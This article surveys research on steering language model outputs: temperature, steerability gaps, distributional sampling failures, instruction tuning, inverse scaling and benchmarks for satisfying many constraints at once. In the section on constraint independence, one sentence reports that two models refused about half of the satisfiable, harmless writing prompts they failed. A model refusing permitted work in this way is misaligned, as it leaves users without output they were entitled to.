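# Controlling what large language models write: what scale does not provide, and the methods for steering outputs

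## What does it mean to control what a language model writes?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot writes by predicting a little text, adding it to what is already there, and predicting again. Controlling such a model means getting its writing to meet a chosen target, such as a summary under 100 words, a letter in a formal tone, or a thousand invented survey answers in the same proportions as a real population's. Users and developers can do this in several ways, from rewording the request to retraining the model. Researchers call their degree of success controllability, or steerability.

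### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short units of text: a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If y is the whole response and y_t its token at position t, the probability of the response is the product of the probabilities at each step:

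p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from this formula, which gives every possible response some probability. Each response is one draw from that distribution, so the same prompt may produce a different response next time. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) also defines a generative model as a learned distribution from which one draws samples.

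A setting named temperature changes how the draw works. The network's raw output for each token i is a score z_i, the logit, and the software converts scores into probabilities by

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities stand. Take two candidate tokens at 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the likeliest token. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, however: whichever was likeliest before is likeliest afterwards.

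### Being able to write something and being likely to

Suppose a user wants a one-line condolence note without a cliché. A good note needs the right token at three points, where the model gives it probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the rest of the note is certain, the chance of getting it is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. The model can write the note, but about 97 samples in 100 will be something else. Fifty samples would include it at least once with a probability of about 78%, but someone would have to read them to find it. If the remaining 0.8 at the first point belongs to a single stock phrase, sampling at a temperature of zero will never produce the good note.

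Real models behave similarly. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts to a requested reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and measured how far each rewrite was from the request. They then generated several rewrites per request and kept the closest. With four rewrites per request, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a median error of 0.404, against 0.429 for a single response from OpenAI's far more capable GPT-4.1. The small model could already produce the better rewrites, but it did so rarely, since each doubling of the number of rewrites, up to 128, cut the median error by at most 0.031. The researchers chose the closest rewrite using the same measure as the final score, so only a user who can score rewrites that precisely can get this gain.

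Soatto and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under idealised assumptions, a language model can express any meaning. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which summarises the proof, adds that the probability of a model expressing a given meaning may be negligible in practice.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) make the distinction measurable in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They split the shortfall between the best conceivable output and the one a user obtains into two gaps. The producibility gap is the difference between the best conceivable output and the best one the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the best output the model can produce and the one the user obtains. To isolate the steerability gap, they showed people an output from a model and asked them to get the same model to reproduce it, which ensured that the model could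 produce the target.

Most of Vafa and colleagues' evidence comes from image generators. Other people judged 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and a user's fifth attempt beat the first in only 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A smaller study with language models had similar results, but pictures are harder to describe in words than most texts are, so the 60% figure should not be applied to writing. They also warn against pursuing steerability alone, because a model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable.

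### Reaching the target, by the right amount, with nothing else changed

Suppose a user has a 200-word email that scores 0.4 for formality on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants it to score 0.6. There may be no wording of the request that gets the model to 0.6, in which case the target is unreachable by prompting, though retraining might still reach it. The model may instead return an email that scores 0.8, which is more formal, as requested, but by too much. This error is called miscalibration. Or the email may score exactly 0.6 but be 320 words long. The extra length is a side effect, which a test that measured only formality would miss.

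Most work on control makes three assumptions, which Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) name in *GenCtrl*: that the target is reachable, that it is reachable from any starting point in the conversation, and that the output follows the setting of the control.

The separate measures matter because a model can score perfectly on one and fail on another. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B returned the source text unchanged for 135 of 1,024 requests, which avoided side effects but made none of the changes the user asked for. Training the model only to avoid side effects raised its average miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463, on a scale where zero is perfect and leaving the text unchanged would score roughly 1.

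### One response or many

Some targets apply to a set of responses as a whole. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, imagine a developer who wants every text to be about sports and half of the texts to mention a female character. They call the first requirement a pointwise constraint, because each text can be checked separately, and the second a distributional constraint, because it can only be checked across the whole set. Anyone who uses a model to simulate survey respondents, or to generate varied data for training other systems, needs distributional control.

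Control can fail even when every answer a model gives is permissible. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It produced 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it produced 37 in 52% of calls. When they specified a distribution of 70% A and 30% B and asked for one draw at a time, it answered A in all 200 calls. Yet when asked to describe the distribution in a single response, it gave 70% and 30%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but they saw the same concentration on a single number in five other families of models.

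Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. On some of these tasks, the top answer's logit was 14 higher than the runner-up's. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2.

Changing the temperature cannot fix other errors. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005. The model assigned heads a probability of 0.678. Temperature preserves the order of the tokens, so no setting can bring heads below one half. The error is in the model's probabilities, and sampling reproduces it. The best fix that Arabi and colleagues tried without retraining removed only 19% of the error. Retraining lowered the probability of heads to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target.

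### Where control can act

Retraining is one of four places at which someone can intervene. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, built a software library at IBM around these four:

- **The prompt.** The user changes the text that goes into the model and leaves the model alone.
- **The weights.** The developer trains the model further, which alters the learned numbers that determine all its later responses.
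- **The activations.** Software changes the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way from the prompt to the next token.
- **The choice of tokens.** Software changes how it selects from the model's probabilities, for instance by blocking some tokens or by raising the temperature.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token so far. Activations exist only while the model runs, so a change to them lasts no longer than the response, whereas a change to the weights is permanent unless someone reverses it.

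Training often uses a reward, a numerical score for a response the model has produced, to adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

Amo Alonso and Pavone think the field relies too heavily on the weights. They argue that acceptable behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and that no training run can cover all of those in advance, so something has to correct the model while it is running. That is a fair point about safety rules that vary with context. But training worked better for the biased coin, where it removed the error after run-time remedies had left most of it in place. In practice developers combine several methods, and Miehling and colleagues note that nobody understands well what each one contributes, because their effects do not simply add up.

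### Scale, capability and tuning

A model's scale is different from its capability, though the two words are often used interchangeably. Scale is the number of weights, or parameters, in the model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Capability is what the model can do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. Price is only a loose guide to size, because chips get cheaper too, but by their estimate the price of computing power has fallen much more slowly.

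*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) provides more direct evidence from 100 models with public weights, released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models reason better than older ones of the same size, but their accuracy on factual questions rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Whether larger models are easier to control is therefore a separate question from whether newer ones are. Liang and colleagues treat controllability as another dimension, independent of knowledge and reasoning.

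The version of the model being tested also matters. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers make the assistants that people use by training a base model further on examples of instructions with good responses, and usually with rewards as well. This post-training makes a model more useful for answering requests, but it reduces control over many responses.

Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on five simple distributions. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and observed shares. It ranges from 0, a perfect match, to 1.

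| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not very good at sampling either, and all three failed on the distributions with five unequal options. But tuning made sampling worse in every family. Extra training itself does not seem to be the cause, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, scored 0.17.

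*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also reports that, in three model families, current post-training can narrow the range of valid answers a model gives and make its defaults harder to change with information in the prompt. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that the stronger the post-training, the harder it is to steer the model this way.

### Controllable text generation as a research field

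Academic work on these problems is called controllable text generation and predates today's chatbots. CTRL, one of the earliest systems, was trained on texts that each began with a code such as "Horror" or "Reviews", so a user could get that kind of writing by starting the prompt with the code. In the notation above, researchers add a condition C to the prompt and aim to sample from p(y | x, C). Liang and colleagues write that the output must meet the condition while remaining fluent, helpful and varied.

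The conditions placed on a model's output can be divided into content control and attribute control. Content control covers form and vocabulary, such as a length limit, a layout, or words that must or must not appear. Attribute control covers sentiment, style, topic and safety. The division matters in practice because a few lines of code can count words, while judging sentiment requires a human reader or another trained model. Control methods can also be sorted by whether they act during training or while the model is generating text.

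Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, sort the methods more finely into training from scratch, fine-tuning an existing model, altering token probabilities, prompting, and hybrids of these. Their search in September 2023 found 110 papers that proposed a model or method. The most common targets of control in these papers were sentiment, topic and required keywords.

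They also reran 12 systems on the same data with the same measures, using three classifiers where earlier papers had often relied on one. The results differed substantially from the published ones and were worse in most cases. Three earlier papers on positive and negative sentiment had each used a different test set and a different classifier, so their scores can't be used to tell which method controls sentiment best.

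## Why does a better text predictor not do what its user wants by default?

Developers train a base model only to give high probability to the token that actually comes next in the training text. If that probability is p, the loss for the token is −log p, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss does not depend on whether the token helps, misleads or insults a reader. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model, could write false and toxic text partly because it was trained to predict the next word in internet text rather than to do the task a user sets.

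To a base model, a request is therefore only evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. If d stands for a kind of document, such as a forum thread or an exam paper, the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) p(y | x, d)

The probability that a text predictor continues a prompt with some text y depends on how likely each kind of document is, given the prompt, and how likely that kind of document is to continue with y. A helpful answer is likely only if the prompt mostly occurs in documents where helpful answers follow.

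Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an invented encyclopedia, without author labels. The encyclopedia had three equally common types of author: the first believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both, despite the contradictions between them. From the network's activations at the fifth token of a new article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network from the average state for the first type, it wrote statements of that type 89% of the time. Without this intervention, it wrote like each type about a third of the time, matching their frequency in the training text. Andreas notes that real models infer authors less reliably and sometimes contradict themselves within a paragraph.

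### A question that leads to more questions

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" into a base model, and 100 documents in its training text contain this line. In 60 of them the line is part of a list and another question follows, in 30 the answer follows, and in 10 something else does. A model gets the lowest possible average loss, 0.90 with natural logarithms, by giving these continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that gave the answer a probability of 0.99 and split the rest evenly between the other two would have an average loss of 3.71, so further training would make it answer less often. As the model gets better at prediction, its chance of writing another question moves closer to 60%, whether it started above or below that.

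Adding "Answer:" on a new line makes an answer more likely without teaching the model anything new about Peru. Suppose that label comes next in 21 of the 30 documents that answer the question, and in only 3 of the 60 lists, where it sits above a blank space for a pupil to fill in. The probability of an answer is then 21/24, or about 88%.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) also traces this behaviour to lists of questions in the training data. Users can work around it by writing the start of the document they want, such as "This is a 1000 word essay on", instead of asking for an essay.

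*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, the model produced three more requests for stories. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped, though it did answer that question about half the time. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour but did not select among the outputs.

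### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how much this matters to users. They tuned three sizes of GPT-3 (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters), first on written examples of good responses and then with a reward learned from people's comparisons of responses. They named the tuned models InstructGPT.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors as judges through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The test prompts came from customers trying out models on OpenAI's website, and the researchers excluded any customer whose prompts they had used in training. About 46% of prompts from this source asked for newly written text, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

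The judges preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. They still preferred InstructGPT when GPT-3 received a prefix of examples to get it to follow instructions. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching for the best prefix. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the judges preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had the prefix.

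Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had produced it, which suggests that the model had not learned only the tastes of the people who trained it. The customers had written their prompts for an earlier InstructGPT model, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results did not change significantly when the researchers used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The evidence is still limited because the judges had to guess what each customer wanted, and they agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

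Tuning also made the models better at following explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. On tasks where the response should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Other results were worse or no better:

- **Academic tests.** Scores fell on two reading comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original prediction training back in reduced the losses and took HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but the other three still lagged.
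- **Toxicity and bias.** InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic responses when the prompt asked for respectful text, and had no advantage when it did not. It was no less biased than GPT-3.
- **Simple mistakes.** Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. It also hedged on easy questions and did worse when a request contained several constraints.

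A model with 1.3 billion parameters is unlikely to store more knowledge than one with 175 billion, so the models' default responses to requests better explain the judges' preference, at least for the mix of everyday tasks that OpenAI's customers sent.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

If a better predictor imitates its training text more closely, it should also repeat that text's common errors more often. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

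Human raters scored each answer for truth and for whether it was informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true.

| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

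The share of true answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4% as the models grew, partly because small models gave more answers that were too vague to be false. The share of answers that were both true and informative hardly changed above 1.3 billion parameters. A human participant gave true answers 94% of the time, and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

The largest GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing drafts on it and discarding those it consistently got right. On the 380 unfiltered questions, the average truth score still fell, from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest. Truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family not used for filtering, from 43.6% to 26.8%. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.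 This supports imitation as the cause, because awkward wording would have hurt the larger models on the trivia too.

A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, then looked for more tasks of this kind. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe 99 submissions, of which 11 won a prize. They tested models whose training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^23 operations, and sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes:

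- **Memorised text.** A prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to choose "fonder".
- **Imitated errors.** The model has to judge a valid argument that people often get wrong: if John has a pet, he has a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet.
- **An easier task nearby.** Asked what a beagle is not a type of, larger models tended to choose "dog", as if the word "not" were absent.
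- **Misleading examples.** Correct examples in the prompt happen to fit a wrong rule as well as the right one.

People found these tasks easy, agreeing with the intended answers on at least 98% of the examples checked. The small models' high scores did not always reflect ability, however. On the argument about John, accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near 0% in large ones. But the correct answer to every question in that set was "Yes", so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly. No submission met the criteria for the contest's larger prizes, partly because the submissions did not show serious consequences outside the test.

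Tuning on human feedback did not reliably fix the problem either. On a task that required copying a sentence with its typing error intact, larger models corrected the error more often, and accuracy fell more steeply with size in two model families tuned this way.

### Some of the curves turn upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 prize tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the contest's largest models. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose steadily on one. They suggest that medium-sized models are just capable enough to do an easier task in place of the intended one, while the largest can ignore the easier task and do the intended one. But on several tasks, the largest PaLM still did no better than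 the smallest.

Lin and colleagues later added TruthfulQA results for newer models, including InstructGPT, whose largest versions also improved with size on a multiple-choice version of the test. Anthropic's model improved with size only after it was trained to behave as if it had a prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. Without that training, it got worse with size, as GPT-3 had.

Tuning cannot explain the rise in every case. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, TruthfulQA scores fell as HellaSwag scores rose until models reached a certain size, beyond which both scores rose. This turning point ranged from 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family to 7 billion in Falcon. Phi and Qwen3 showed no fall, which Amin attributes to carefully selected training data. The turning points are rough estimates. Even for Pythia, the family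 with the best data for estimating it, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, and the upper end exceeds the size of the largest Pythia model.

More recent assistants do well on many of the prize tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three scored above 98% on arguments like the one about John, and most were nearly perfect on the two tasks with misleading examples. These models are heavily tuned and can reason before answering, so their scores do not isolate the effect of size.

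Larger models still do worse on some problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%) on which models of up to 10 billion parameters outscore models of 70 billion or more, 66.1% to 41.5%. Choosing problems because small models did better on them exaggerates the gap, but such problems do not appear to be limited to a contest designed to find them.

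### Larger models learn more from examples

Supporters of scale can fairly reply that a base model works better when the prompt includes a few solved examples instead of just a question. The examples make the right kind of answer a much more likely continuation, and larger models are often better at using them. Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt for four tasks on which PaLM had kept getting worse with scale. Performance on each task then either fell and rose again with scale or stayed flat, and the largest PaLM improved on all four.

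McKenzie and colleagues also found that examples improved the trend on most prize tasks. But on a task about rounding numbers to significant figures, every model they tested with examples did worse than it did without them.

Examples can also teach the wrong lesson. One prize task gives ten examples of bets in which good odds always led to a win and bad odds to a loss, then asks about a bet with bad odds that happened to win. Small models scored around chance. Many larger models learned to judge bets by their outcomes and scored below chance, while the more capable GPT-4 answered correctly. With scale, models got better at finding a pattern well before they got better at choosing between two patterns that both fit the examples.

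### Default behaviour and ability

A base model can fail to answer a request even when it has the ability to. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) tested this with AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of responses. The base version of Llama-2-7B won only 2.4% of comparisons against an instruction-tuned version. After training on good responses alone, without the requests they answered, it won 43.3%, where 50% would be a tie. The same method raised OLMo-7B's win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%. The base models must already have had most of the ability to match a response to a request, and training on responses made them use it by default.

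Tuning takes little compute compared with the original training, which fits this account. Ouyang and colleagues used 60 petaflop/s-days to train the largest InstructGPT, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. OpenAI says the process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts.

Still, changing the default does not fix every failure. The prompt that nearly tripled GPT-3's truthfulness on TruthfulQA did so mostly by getting the model to give more non-answers. It raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Tuning roughly doubled that share, but it remained far below the human participant's 87%.

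## How many instructions can models satisfy at once, and does scale help?

People often give a model several instructions at once. A shop might want a product description in German, under 80 words, with the price in the first sentence and no exclamation marks, and its website may reject a text that breaks any of these rules. InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, did worse when a request contained several constraints. Researchers have since tested how fast performance falls as the number of constraints grows, and whether larger or newer models do better.

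### Checking a response with a program

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning the keyword "AI" at least three times. A program gives the same result every time, while human judges are slow and expensive and a model used as a judge may be biased.

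IFEval is now too easy to distinguish between the best models. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models score close to 100% on it, and *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) notes that some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters score above 80%. But an IFEval prompt has at most three constraints, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can follow longer lists.

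There are two ways to score a longer list. Suppose a test has m prompts with n constraints each, and s_ij is 1 if response i satisfies constraint j and 0 if it does not. Then

per-constraint rate = (1/mn) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

all-constraints rate = (1/m) Σ_i ∏_j s_ij

If one response satisfies all three of its constraints and another satisfies two of three, the per-constraint rate is 83% and the all-constraints rate is 50%. The shop with the strict website needs the all-constraints rate.

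### How small errors compound

If a model satisfies each constraint with probability p, and success on one does not affect the others, it satisfies all n constraints with probability p^n. When p is 95%, the model satisfies two out of two constraints 90% of the time, five out of five 77% of the time and ten out of ten 60% of the time. To satisfy all ten 90% of the time, it has to satisfy each one about 99% of the time.

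Real models show a similar decline. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) added between one and ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks, so that only the number of instructions changed. The all-constraints rate fell steadily in every model they tested. A simple regression on the number of instructions, fitted to results for up to nine, predicted the rate for ten with an average error of 0.03.

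### Up to twelve constraints at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 newer models on prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types that programs can check. One example asks for a short essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", with no word longer than eight characters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Software rejected combinations it could prove impossible. At 12 constraints, it rejected about 98% of the combinations drawn.

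Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate on prompts with k constraints closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each added constraint made the model about 8% less likely to satisfy any given one. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints, the models satisfied 40.7% of individual constraints, but all eight in only 5.7% of responses. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, dropped below an all-constraints rate of 50% at seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

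Success depends heavily on the type of constraint. Models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time, but when told not to use any word twice, they succeeded only 28% of the time. Many of these failures were near misses, since responses to that instruction averaged 79% in partial credit. Success rates also fell about twice as fast for constraints on structure and order, such as an exact number of sentences, as for constraints on vocabulary. Few users ask for a text without a repeated word, so these rates are better evidence of how performance declines than of how often models succeed on ordinary requests.

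Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models:

- **Planning.** Asking the model to plan before writing made no consistent difference.
- **Self-correction.** Asking the model to check and revise its response raised the all-constraints rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude Opus 4.7.
- **Retries.** Taking the best of five responses let models handle one or two more constraints. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, less than half of the 51 to 54 points that five independent attempts would have brought. The five responses were worded differently but tended to fail in the same way.

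A larger limit on output length also helped. With no other change, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying several constraints at once is roughly the product of their individual success rates. To check this, she measured how often each pair of constraints failed together and found an average correlation of only 0.067. The most strongly correlated pairs depended on the same feature of the text. For instance, a response with the wrong number of sentences also fails to spell out a word with the first letter of each sentence.

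However, 0.407^8 is about 0.08%, and the models satisfied all eight constraints 5.7% of the time, roughly 75 times as often. Part of the gap comes from averaging over very unequal models. Raising each model's rate at eight constraints to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three quarters of that.

The rest must come from differences between prompts given to the same model. GPT-5.5 satisfied 85.8% of constraints on prompts with six. If failures were independent, it would have satisfied all six on 40% of those prompts, but it did so on at least 50%. For Claude Opus 4.7 on prompts with five constraints, independence predicts 33%, and the actual rate was again at least 50%. Some prompts combine easy constraints, so a model has a good chance of satisfying all of them. Other responses fail almost every constraint at once, which means more of the remaining responses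 are perfect for the same overall share of constraints satisfied. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed, and some models left their reasoning in the text that the programs scored.

Even a weak correlation between constraints can make it several times more likely that all eight are satisfied. Suppose that success rates vary between prompts just enough to give every pair of constraints a correlation of 0.067. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of such variation, eight constraints that are each satisfied 40.7% of the time would all be satisfied together 0.5% of the time, six times the rate expected if failures were independent.

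Vasileva also compares actual success with a prediction that assumes constraints are satisfied independently. On prompts with a single constraint, actual success is 26 points higher than predicted. Dependence between constraints can't explain this gap, since there is only one constraint. The prediction is too low because it uses success rates averaged over prompts of all lengths, including the hardest. Multiplying average rates therefore gives a pessimistic estimate, and anyone who needs a particular set of constraints to hold together should measure directly how often all of them are met.

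### Constraints spread over a conversation

Users often add requirements during a conversation. Xu and colleagues built the ComplexIF benchmark to test how models handle this. Each of its 1,245 tasks has 4 to 10 user turns and one to three constraints that a program can check. The earlier replies are already written, so the model under test writes only the last one, which must satisfy every constraint stated so far, such as putting a keyword at an exact position.

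Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, satisfied every constraint on 48.4% of tasks, while the average was 25.1%. On average, the models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Over this short range, adding constraints did not make each one harder to satisfy, since the per-constraint rate stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. As in Vasileva's data, the all-constraints rate fell more slowly than multiplying the single-constraint rate predicts. For three constraints, that prediction is under 4% (0.334^3), compared with the observed 12.5%.

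Xu and colleagues kept a task only if GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied every constraint in at least one of up to eight final responses, so contradictory instructions cannot explain the low scores. But the filter also removes hard tasks. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the task passes the filter with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is 57% if p is 0.1 and 8% if p is 0.01. Most of the remaining tasks had a single constraint, and the researchers resampled to even out the numbers. The three-constraint tasks that passed are probably easier than typical ones, so the fall from 33.4% to 12.5% may understate how much adding constraints lowers scores.

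Conversation length made no detectable difference between 4 and 10 turns, and models satisfied constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last. Longer conversations do seem to reduce accuracy. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews SEQUOR, a test with 50-turn conversations. From the first turn to the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint, more than 38% with several at once, and more than 40% when the constraints arrived one after another. The drop with one constraint is the clearest evidence of an effect of length, because the number of constraints stays the same, but it is much smaller than the other two.

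The tests also differ in that SEQUOR scores compliance throughout the conversation, while ComplexIF supplies earlier replies written by a strong model, which may serve as good examples to copy.

Repeating the instructions may help. Kutomanov also describes MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns, with up to six requirements to follow at once. The share of requirements they satisfied fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 points on average, so part of the difficulty was finding instructions scattered through the conversation.

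### One section or the whole text

Constraints can also differ in how much of the text they cover. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, asked 17 models to write documents on given topics. Some prompts supplied an outline and tied each constraint to one section, for example by requiring the history section to be in German. Others had no outline and applied every constraint to the whole text.

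| Model | Constraints tied to sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

These scores are weighted averages over individual constraints. If GPT-5.5 satisfied each of 20 independent constraints 96% of the time, it would satisfy all 20 in only 44% of documents.

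The prompts with outlines had about ten times as many constraints, which may be why GPT-5 nano, a small model, did worse on them. Among prompts with at most ten constraints, all but one of the models scored significantly lower when the constraints covered the whole text. A long list is therefore easier to satisfy when each item applies to a short, clearly marked passage.

Some of the difference may come from the test. The researchers did not check all of a task's constraints against one another, and conflicts are more likely when every constraint applies to the same text. Unlike ComplexIF, the benchmark does not filter out tasks that nobody can solve.

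Outlines help less when they are nested. Mao and Chen wrote 600 prompts with up to three levels of structure, such as a list inside a section inside a document, and used a program to check every constraint. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint on 86.7% of flat prompts, 49.3% of prompts with one level of nesting and 35.3% of those with three. With three levels, five of the seven models did so on 6% of prompts or fewer.

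This is compatible with GPT-5.5's 0.96 on sections, because Mao and Chen count only perfect responses. Their programs also fail every constraint inside a missing or malformed container, so one misplaced heading can make several constraints fail. Exact counts were the hardest constraints in their test too, and the seven models together met exact character counts only 53.5% of the time.

### Dozens or hundreds of instructions

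In 2025, the IFScale benchmark tested 20 models on writing a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. According to Kutomanov's review, the best model included 68% of the specified words when given 500. Some reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, were almost perfect up to a certain number of words, after which their accuracy fell quickly. GPT-4.1's accuracy declined steadily, while GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. When the list of words was long, most errors were omissions. The models tested are now old.

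*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in July 2026. The prompts had 10 to 160 rules, such as required and forbidden words, a word count range and an exact opening. Once the prompts reached 80 rules, no model produced a perfect response, whether the rules came as a list, a table or plain prose. The models may still have followed most of the rules, because a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect response less than 2% of the time.

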